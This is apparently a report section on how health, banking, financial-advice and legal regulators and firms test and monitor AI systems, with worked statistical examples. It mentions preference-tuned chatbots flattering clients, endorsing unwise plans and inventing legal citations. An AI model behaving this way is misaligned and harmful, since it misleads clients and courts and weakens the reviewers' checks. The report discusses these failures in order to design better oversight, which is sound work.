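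A predetermined change control plan lets a regulator or approved assessment body agree in advance on certain updates, the tests they must pass and how to reverse them. American law has allowed such plans since 2022. NHS England explored one for a language-model tool that summarizes hospital records at discharge. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) presents the project as a way to improve AI quickly while keeping patients safe. The plan covered changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring. It linked approval to measures the team would track in use, such as completeness and the rate of invented content, and blocked any change that missed its threshold.

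Such a plan would catch overfitting to narrow conditions only if its tests included the relevant conditions. If the triage assistant's plan required an update to score 95% again on complete case notes, the update could pass and still do worse on patients' messages. It would be better to require testing the old and new versions on the same recent messages, with separate results for emergencies and important groups of patients.

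Testing both versions on the same messages also makes smaller losses detectable. Suppose the old version catches 184 of 200 emergencies and the new one catches 172, a fall from 92% to 86%. With two separate samples of 200, the confidence interval for the difference would just include zero. With a shared sample, the health service can focus on the messages where the versions disagree. The new version might miss 16 emergencies that the old one caught and catch 4 that the old one missed. If both versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

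A hospital can make this comparison only if it knows the model has changed. Participants in the Airlock reported that the behaviour of another company's language model can change in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. In its contract, a hospital can ask for notice of model changes or access to a fixed version. It can also run the same test messages at regular intervals, which would detect an unannounced change in the model but not a change in the hospital's patients. It should keep those messages private and replace some of them over time so that developers cannot tune the model to them.

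British rules on change control plans may leave out many of the products that need them most. Draft regulations in 2026 included these plans only for devices that require outside assessment, which excludes Class I products such as TORTUS. The rules also don't cover general chatbots that are not medical devices, so their makers can change the model without showing a medical regulator that its advice is still safe.

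## How financial firms and their supervisors check AI systems

Banks were checking mathematical models long before chatbots existed, because a flawed loan-pricing model can lose money for years before anyone notices. Their method, model risk management, works best on models that forecast a number, which the bank can later compare with what happened. A chatbot that helps a client choose a pension makes no such forecast, so the bank needs another way to judge its advice.

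### How banks check a numerical model

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. The consultancy CRA (2026) says it served as the industry's operating manual for the following 15 years. The agencies replaced it in April 2026, but its main steps remain in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

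Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default. It records the model in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to show their risks. The developers also record the model's purpose, such as assessing salaried applicants for personal loans. If the bank later wants to use the model for self-employed applicants, it should first consider how well the model works for them and whether its controls are still adequate.

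Objective experts then validate the model. They examine its assumptions and data, and may compare its estimates with those of another model for the same applicants. Regulators call this scrutiny "effective challenge". The reviewers need expertise, independence and enough influence in the bank to get a model changed.

In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 4%, the bank should expect about 400 defaults. Chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than about 40, so 520 defaults would be a clear sign of a problem. The cause might be a bad model or a recession that hit many borrowers at once, and the bank would have to find out which before correcting anything.

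Staff monitor the model for as long as the bank uses it, watching for changes in clients, products and markets that could make the original validation outdated. Narrow-condition overfitting appears under these same changes, so monitoring is as relevant to a chatbot as to a loan model.

### Which rules cover language models

The new American guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, explains the exclusion by calling these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and most conversations with a language model would not fit that definition.

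SR 26-2 is looser than its predecessor in other ways. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The 2011 text had no size threshold, according to Management Solutions, another consultancy. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices.

Banks still have to manage the risks of their chatbots, but the agencies let them choose the controls. A bank could therefore review its loan-default model more formally than a chatbot that tells customers which loan to take. The agencies plan to request information about banks' use of generative AI before deciding what to do next.

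The British equivalent is SS1/23, a 2023 statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness. It took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model performs badly. Its definition of a model is broader than the American one because the output can be qualitative, so it could include a system that produces text. But the PRA is mainly concerned with whether a model could endanger the bank, and a chatbot can give thousands of clients poor advice without putting the bank at risk.

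In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and autonomous agents. The framework uses the name "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies now use for AI. Its main principle is that stronger controls may be appropriate when a failure would do more harm. A simple program that can move customers' money may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC also recognizes that validating a system once has limits, since the system's behaviour may change with its instructions or a supplier's update.

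Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework warns about customer-facing chatbots making false statements on fees, rates and account terms. The warning is useful, but a chatbot can quote every fee correctly and still recommend the wrong account. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

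In October 2026, American regulators were asking banks about AI agents in cyber defence, Chinese-developed models and ways to shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The answers would not show whether a chatbot's advice suits its clients.

### Applying the same steps to a chatbot

Suppose a bank licenses a preference-tuned language model and turns it into an adviser on savings and pensions. Even its entry in the bank's model inventory is harder to keep accurate than a loan model's. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* notes that American state examiners may ask even a firm that believes it uses no AI for lists of its software and suppliers, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update. A useful entry for the adviser would include the model's version, its hidden instructions and any search tools,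 since changing any of these could change the advice.

A bank that buys a language model probably cannot inspect the preference data used to tune it. The Federal Reserve's guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still recommends that banks learn how a bought model was designed and how well it performs. For a language model, that mostly means testing its answers.

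Those tests can be unreliable even when the reviewers are independent of the developers. Wen and colleagues found that people who had no part in training a model accepted more of its wrong answers after preference tuning. A bank could reduce this risk by having a qualified adviser list the suitable options for each client before anyone sees the chatbot's answer. Reviewers would then compare the answer with the list, so a persuasive explanation would be less likely to sway them.

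Comparing a chatbot's advice with a rival model's also misses mistakes that both models make. Suppose a bank's chatbot and a competitor each give unsuitable advice in 4% of cases, and reviewers read only the cases where the two disagree. If the errors are independent, the reviewers will find 96% of the chatbot's mistakes. If the two models make the same mistake in 3% of cases, perhaps because raters with similar tastes trained both, the reviewers will find only a quarter of them. Reviewers therefore also need to read a sample of the cases where the models agree.

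### Duties to the client

Other rules protect the customer directly. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. They must consider factors such as the customer's age, existing investments, tax position, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has a similar suitability rule for recommendations that Regulation Best Interest does not cover. Portfolios based mostly on stated risk tolerance, like many of those in Ross and Lo's study, would be hard to defend under these rules.

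Regulators have generally applied existing duties to AI instead of writing new ones. FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules cover generative AI as they do any other technology. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reminded firms the same year that they must still act in clients' best interests when they use AI. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The rules might have applied to a chatbot tuned to keep customers trading, but the SEC withdrew them in 2025.

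In the UK, a firm's duties depend partly on whether it gives guidance or regulated advice. Guidance explains the options, while regulated advice recommends a course of action to a particular person and must be suitable for them. A newer category, targeted support, lets firms make suggestions designed for groups of customers in similar circumstances.

A chatbot can move from guidance to advice within one conversation. It might explain how a pension differs from an ISA, and the client might then mention a debt and ask which to choose. If raters preferred direct answers, tuning may have made the chatbot more likely to recommend one. A firm that offers only guidance should test for this by having simulated clients ask for a recommendation several times in different words.

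British firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of how firms apply it to AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the better firms tested outcomes for customers with different characteristics and in different scenarios, then monitored results after launch. Of the practices these regulators describe, this combination of testing and monitoring is best suited to finding narrow-condition overfitting. It would also address the problem in the study by Kempermann and colleagues, where average safety ratings hid poor ratings for highly vulnerable clients.

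Whether a check works depends on what the firm measures. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a firm that used AI to reword its responses to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who considered it clearer. That is better than assuming the wording was clear, as some firms did. But a customer can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it. The firm could have tested understanding by asking the consumers what it had decided and what they could do next.

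Identifying vulnerable clients is also difficult, because a client who writes cheerfully about an unaffordable loan may give few signs of trouble. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm that kept a live list of warning signs, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing them.

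These duties apply to regulated firms, so they don't cover general chatbots. The FCA has asked AI companies to add clear, consistent disclaimers, according to The Paypers. Disclaimers could correct users' mistaken belief that they are protected, but would not improve the advice.

### What the FCA's live tests have shown

Since October 2025 the FCA has also worked directly with firms that are ready to use AI with customers, in a scheme called AI Live Testing. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help the firms decide how to evaluate and monitor their AI systems. Some of these systems give financial advice or help people resolve debts, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA's AI testing scheme to focus on financial advice*.

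The FCA used what it learned from the scheme in its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice. It presents them as illustrations, so they cannot show how often AI advice fails or which tests catch the most failures. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation may not represent the whole industry either, because firms choose whether to apply and those with weak controls have less reason to.

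An earlier FCA experiment compared a chatbot offering guidance on cash savings with a web page of questions and answers, and measured customers' decisions. Adding the chatbot to the page did not help participants choose the right account (Mortgage Solutions, 2025). The chatbot used predetermined questions and answers, so the result may not apply to modern chatbots that converse freely. Customers' decisions are still a good measure, because a customer can enjoy using a chatbot and choose the wrong account.

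### Judging advice before the outcome is known

Outcomes analysis works for loan defaults because the bank soon learns whether borrowers have repaid, but the results of pension advice can take decades to appear. Suppose a chatbot steers a 32-year-old with £10,000 in her pension into a fund that charges one percentage point a year more than an equivalent one. If the cheaper fund grows by 5% a year after charges and the other by 4%, she will have about £39,500 at 67 instead of £55,200. After the first year the difference is only £100, which ordinary market movements could easily hide.

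A reviewer who compared the two funds' charges could find this mistake on the day of the advice. Suitability review therefore has to replace much of outcomes analysis for conversations. The reviewer judges whether the recommendation was reasonable given the client's circumstances and what anyone could have known at the time. This also avoids giving credit for a reckless investment that happens to do well.

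The conversation alone may not contain enough information to judge the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot never asked about the client's debts, its advice may look reasonable to someone who reads only the transcript. For a sample of clients, the bank should collect the missing facts from its own records or a follow-up interview. In tests with invented clients, the bank can write each client's full circumstances in advance and check whether the chatbot discovers them.

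Loans give faster feedback, but repayment records can still mislead. An £8,000 loan at 10% a year costs about £258 a month over three years, including roughly £1,290 in total interest. Over seven years it costs about £133 a month, but the total interest rises to about £3,160. If a chatbot recommends the longer loan to people who could comfortably afford the shorter one, fewer of them may miss payments and most may be pleased with the low monthly cost. The advice would then score well on both repayment and satisfaction, even though it cost each of them almost £1,900 extra. For someone who could not afford £258 a month, the longer loan might be right.

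Client satisfaction is an especially poor measure of advice quality when developers have tuned a model to please. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants were more willing to use one adviser even though it did not guide them better. The qualities that raise satisfaction scores may also be the ones people favoured in the preference data, as in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

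Suppose one client in ten arrives with an unwise plan. An adviser that endorses these plans satisfies 95% of the clients who have them, while one that challenges the plans satisfies 60%. Both satisfy 85% of other clients. The first adviser's overall score is 86% and the second's is 82.5%, so a bank that chose by satisfaction would pick the one that endorses unwise plans. Satisfaction scores can still show whether people find a service slow or confusing, but the bank should measure suitability separately.

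### A client group hidden by the average

A suitability review can also miss a serious failure if the bank looks only at the overall result. Suppose 96% of a chatbot's recommendations are suitable, but for clients with irregular incomes, who make up 5% of cases, the figure is only 50%. The rate for everyone else must then be

(0.96 − 0.05 × 0.50) / 0.95 = 0.984, or 98.4%

Among 10,000 clients, the numbers are:

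| | Clients | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,350 | 150 |
| All clients | 10,000 | 9,600 | 400 |

The smaller group receives over 60% of the unsuitable advice. A larger sample would reveal this only if the bank separated the groups. With 1,000 reviewed cases and a result of 96%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 95% to 97%, making the bank more confident in a misleading average.

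If the bank separates them, a small sample is enough to detect such a large failure. Suppose it requires at least 90% of recommendations in every group to be suitable, and investigates a group if four or more of 12 sampled recommendations are unsuitable. A group with a true suitability rate of exactly 90% would trigger an investigation 2.6% of the time, compared with 93% of the time for a group with a rate of 50%.

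To find those 12 clients with irregular incomes by random sampling, the bank would need to review 240 cases on average, and about 360 to have a 95% chance of finding at least 12. If it already records how clients earn their money, it can select 12 directly. To measure the group's suitability rate to within about ten percentage points, the bank would need to review roughly 96 clients from the group, or a random sample of around 1,900 clients.

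These calculations assume that reviewers recognize unsuitable advice. If they miss half of it because the explanations are convincing, the group's apparent suitability rate rises to 75%, and the chance that a sample of 12 cases triggers an investigation falls from 93% to 35%. Review quality can therefore matter as much as sample size.

The bank may not know in advance which groups to check. If it tests 40 groups with 12 cases each, it should expect about one false alarm even if every group exactly meets the 90% standard, so it should confirm any failure with new cases. It can also look for patterns in the mistakes. In a random sample of 1,000 cases, about 40 recommendations would be unsuitable, and about 25 of those would involve irregular incomes. Someone reading the 40 cases together could notice this even if nobody had thought to record which customers had irregular incomes.

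A change in the bank's mix of clients could make the problem worse even if the chatbot stayed the same. If clients with irregular incomes grew from 5% to 15% of cases, overall suitability would fall from 96% to about 91%. The bank could get an early warning by monitoring its mix of clients, but only if it already knew that the chatbot served this group badly.

As with the triage assistant, the bank could look for the cause by clearly stating the missing fact, here the irregular income, in the first message and rerunning the failed cases. If the advice became suitable, instructing the model to ask about income might be enough.

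The bank would also have to help the clients who had already received bad advice. According to Legal 500, the OCC's framework suggests that after an AI error, banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that they have put it right. For the clients with irregular incomes, that would mean reviewing all 500 cases, including those of satisfied clients who never complained, to find the 250 with unsuitable advice.

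## How the legal profession checks AI-assisted advice

The legal profession relies mostly on the lawyer who gives the advice or signs the document to verify what the AI produced. A careful lawyer can catch a mistake whatever caused it. But few rules require anyone to test the system before people rely on it, as a bank can do with a loan model. People who act on a chatbot's answer without a lawyer don't get the lawyer's check either.

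### The lawyer's duty to verify

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association explained how its model rules of professional conduct apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's abilities and limits, protect clients' confidential information, supervise colleagues who use AI, and correct false citations or misleading arguments before they reach a court. The opinion isn't binding, but most states have adopted some version of the rules it interprets. In February 2025, Texas applied its own conduct rules to generative AI in Opinion 705 (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026).

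Under the ABA's opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This encourages some testing in advance, but the result may not hold if the documents change. A firm that tested the tool on office leases would need to test it again before using it on hospital leases.

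The main English authority is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives or the official law reports, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies if they rely on someone else's AI research. The court also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

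The second case shows why lawyers need to do more than confirm that a cited case exists. A man seeking £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company did legal research partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 (40%) were to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point they were cited for.

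### Court rules on filings

Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rule. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit will certify that a human has independently verified it. That person must confirm that the authorities exist, the quotations and citations are accurate, and each authority supports the point made. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) reports that the court can strike out a filing or dismiss an appeal if a party doesn't comply.

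The first draft of the Tenth Circuit's rule covered only documents prepared with generative AI, but the final version covers every filing, so the court will not have to work out whether a lawyer used AI. That was hard to settle in the Ayinde case, where the barrister who cited five invented cases denied using generative AI to prepare them.

Other courts rely on existing duties. The Fifth Circuit rejected an AI-specific rule in 2024, then fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 for failing to verify an AI-assisted brief and lacking candor about it, according to The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards*. In October 2026, a judge in Brooklyn held that Rule 11, which applies in federal trial courts, already requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) reports that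 she found a violation over an invented case but imposed no sanction. Another judge had already warned the lawyer about future errors.

In its final report on 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended a practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules. Witnesses would have to declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in written arguments, but the rules would make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for each document, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). This gives the named lawyer a strong reason to check carefully, but it doesn't show how often the checks miss an error.

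### Checking a short memo

The facts of the Ayinde case provide material for an example. A homeless man has asked a council to review its decision that he is not a priority for housing. He hopes the council has to house him in the meantime, and an AI tool drafts this invented memo:

> The council must house you until the review ends. Section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 imposes this duty, and in *El Gendi v Camden* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin) the High Court held that a council had breached it. Your claim is strong.

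The lawyer first confirms that the cited authorities exist. *El Gendi* does not exist, but its citation number belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates, so checking that the number is real would not be enough. The lawyer has to open the judgment and check that the case name matches.

The lawyer then reads each source to see whether it supports the memo. Under section 188(3), a council "may" provide housing during a review, so it has the power to do so but not the duty the memo describes. The error favours the client, and a lawyer who checked only that the Act exists would miss it.

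Lawyers then check whether the law is still current. Parliament may have amended the section, or a higher court may have overruled a case. Lawyers can use a citator, a database that links each case to later decisions about it.

Suppose the lawyer corrects both errors and the tool writes a second memo. This memo accurately describes the council's power and cites a real case, still good law, in which a court overturned a refusal to provide housing. It again concludes that the claim is strong, but it leaves out a later decision that upheld a refusal on facts much closer to the client's. The lawyer can find the missing decision by searching for cases on the issue, including those that help the council, instead of checking only the cases in the memo.

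| Check | Invented case | "Must" instead of "may" | Omitted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Does it support the point? | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Is it still good law? | Caught if the lawyer looks up the name | Missed | Usually missed |
| Is contrary authority missing? | Missed | May be caught | Caught |

The second memo emphasizes what the client wants to hear, which resembles the sycophancy that preference tuning can amplify. A model could also omit the decision because its search missed it. As with the performance-pay dispute, asking the tool to advise the other side, here the council, would help distinguish these causes.

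Comparing the tool's advice to each side can also reveal excessive optimism, even when the memo cites all the right cases. Suppose the tool gives the client a 70% chance of winning when advising the client, and gives the council a 65% chance when advising the council. If one side must win, the two figures should add up to 100%. They add up to 135%, so at least one estimate is too favourable, though the comparison doesn't reveal which. A firm could run this test on old files before letting lawyers use the tool.

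Conduct rules address omissions less directly than invented cases. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant authorities they know of that are likely to affect the result. A lawyer who trusts an incomplete memo may not know of them, but the duty to give competent advice still requires adequate research. The Tenth Circuit's draft rule would have required a human to check the accuracy of the legal analysis, and The National Law Review argued that this should include fair treatment of contrary law. The final rule, as Baker Botts summarizes it, requires each cited authority to support its point, and the second memo would meet that requirement. The rule's general reference to ethical obligations may cover a serious omission.

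### A proposed rule on AI evidence

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require American courts to examine an AI system's reliability when its output is offered at trial without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. For example, the rule would cover a facial recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software.

The committee responsible for the rule has not recommended adopting it. It revised the proposal in May 2026 and planned further study (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The output would also have to apply reliable methods properly to the facts of the case. The draft note warns about using a system for purposes its makers did not intend, where a tool that works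 under narrow conditions can fail.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The rule would cover evidence at trial, not legal advice or lawyers' written arguments. At a meeting in October, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software output. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider AI rules project, according to Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

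### Tests and approvals before use

Firms are not legally required to test a system, but those that want to can consult independent comparisons. Vals AI, an American testing company, published a report in February 2025 that compared four commercial products with lawyers on legal tasks such as extracting facts and answering questions about documents. The best product, Harvey, scored 94.8% on questions about supplied documents. Lawyers did better at marking up contracts, scoring about 80% compared with 65% for the best product.

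A second Vals report, in October 2025, tested legal research. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers. The score combined accuracy, source quality and whether the answer suited its purpose. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two of the largest providers, did not take part. The results are evidence that AI research can match lawyers' work on set questions, but they don't show whether the AI would change its answer to please a client with a strong opinion.

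Law firms also run their own tests. Linklaters wrote 50 difficult questions about English law and had its lawyers mark the answers out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. The best model scored 4.4 in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 in early 2025. These models are now old, but the marking scheme is still useful because it scores clarity separately from correctness. When Allen & Overy tried Harvey, it reported that 3,500 lawyers had asked about 40,000 questions, which is a measure of usage rather than accuracy.

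Insurers can influence firms by asking about their AI policies and training before setting a premium. In England, however, the minimum terms for solicitors' insurance limit what insurers can exclude, which protects clients who lose money because of an AI mistake. An insurer may learn from an application form that a firm has a policy on checking citations, but not whether its lawyers follow it.

Regulators can also examine a service before it opens. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, approved Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The regulator sought assurance about quality checks, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and invented content. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work.

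These limits prevent some failures by keeping the system within a narrow task. Continued checking still matters because the SRA approved the safeguards but did not publish an error rate for the firm's letters or claims. As with the bank's clients, a small random sample could miss rare failures, so solicitors should deliberately include unusual cases, such as debts that the customer disputes.

### People without a lawyer

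A tenant who asks a general chatbot about an eviction has none of these professional checks. If the tenant later files a document in court, a judge or opponent may notice a case that the chatbot invented. But if the chatbot wrongly says that the tenant has no defence and the tenant moves out, a court may never see the mistake.

People may also not know how to check an answer. The Ayinde judgment describes an earlier tax appeal in which a Mrs Harber gave a tribunal nine decisions in her favour, none of them genuine. She did not know about the public websites for checking them. In another appeal, a tribunal suggested asking AI tools to cite specific paragraphs and to identify weaknesses in the user's case. The High Court of Justice doubted that asking about weaknesses would reduce the risk much. It considered checking against an authoritative source to be the critical safeguard, but this is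 hard for someone who cannot interpret that source.

American states generally prohibit people without a licence from practising law, but it is unclear how these rules apply to a chatbot. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a settled disability claim. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit. Nippon was the woman's opponent, so a victory for Nippon would not necessarily compensate users who receive bad advice. England restricts only certain legal activities, such as conducting litigation, so a company can offer general legal advice without a lawyer.

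Product terms put much of the responsibility on the user. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using its services for tailored legal advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. These terms may help the company defend a claim, but they do not stop ChatGPT from answering a tenant's legal question.

Regulators can use consumer law to punish false advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalized in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Enforcement like this gives companies a reason to test what they advertise, but it is harder to use against a general chatbot that makes no promise about legal quality.

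In *Godwin v Godwin*, a 2026 dispute between two brothers, the judge gave less weight to statements from witnesses who had edited them with ChatGPT and had not given the court their first drafts, according to Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI*. The same article describes practitioners' concern that chatbots tell people in disputes what they want to hear and make them less willing to settle. This concern is based on the impressions of lawyers and companies who deal with such complaints, not on measurements of the chatbots' advice.

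The Civil Justice Council had not planned to consider people without lawyers, but changed its mind after the responses to its consultation. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), it now recommends urgent work on guidance for them, including on public AI tools, and its proposed practice direction would apply to them too. Clear guidance could help people find genuine cases and avoid harmful filings. It would do less for someone who receives a one-sided answer and rejects a fair settlement without ever going to court.
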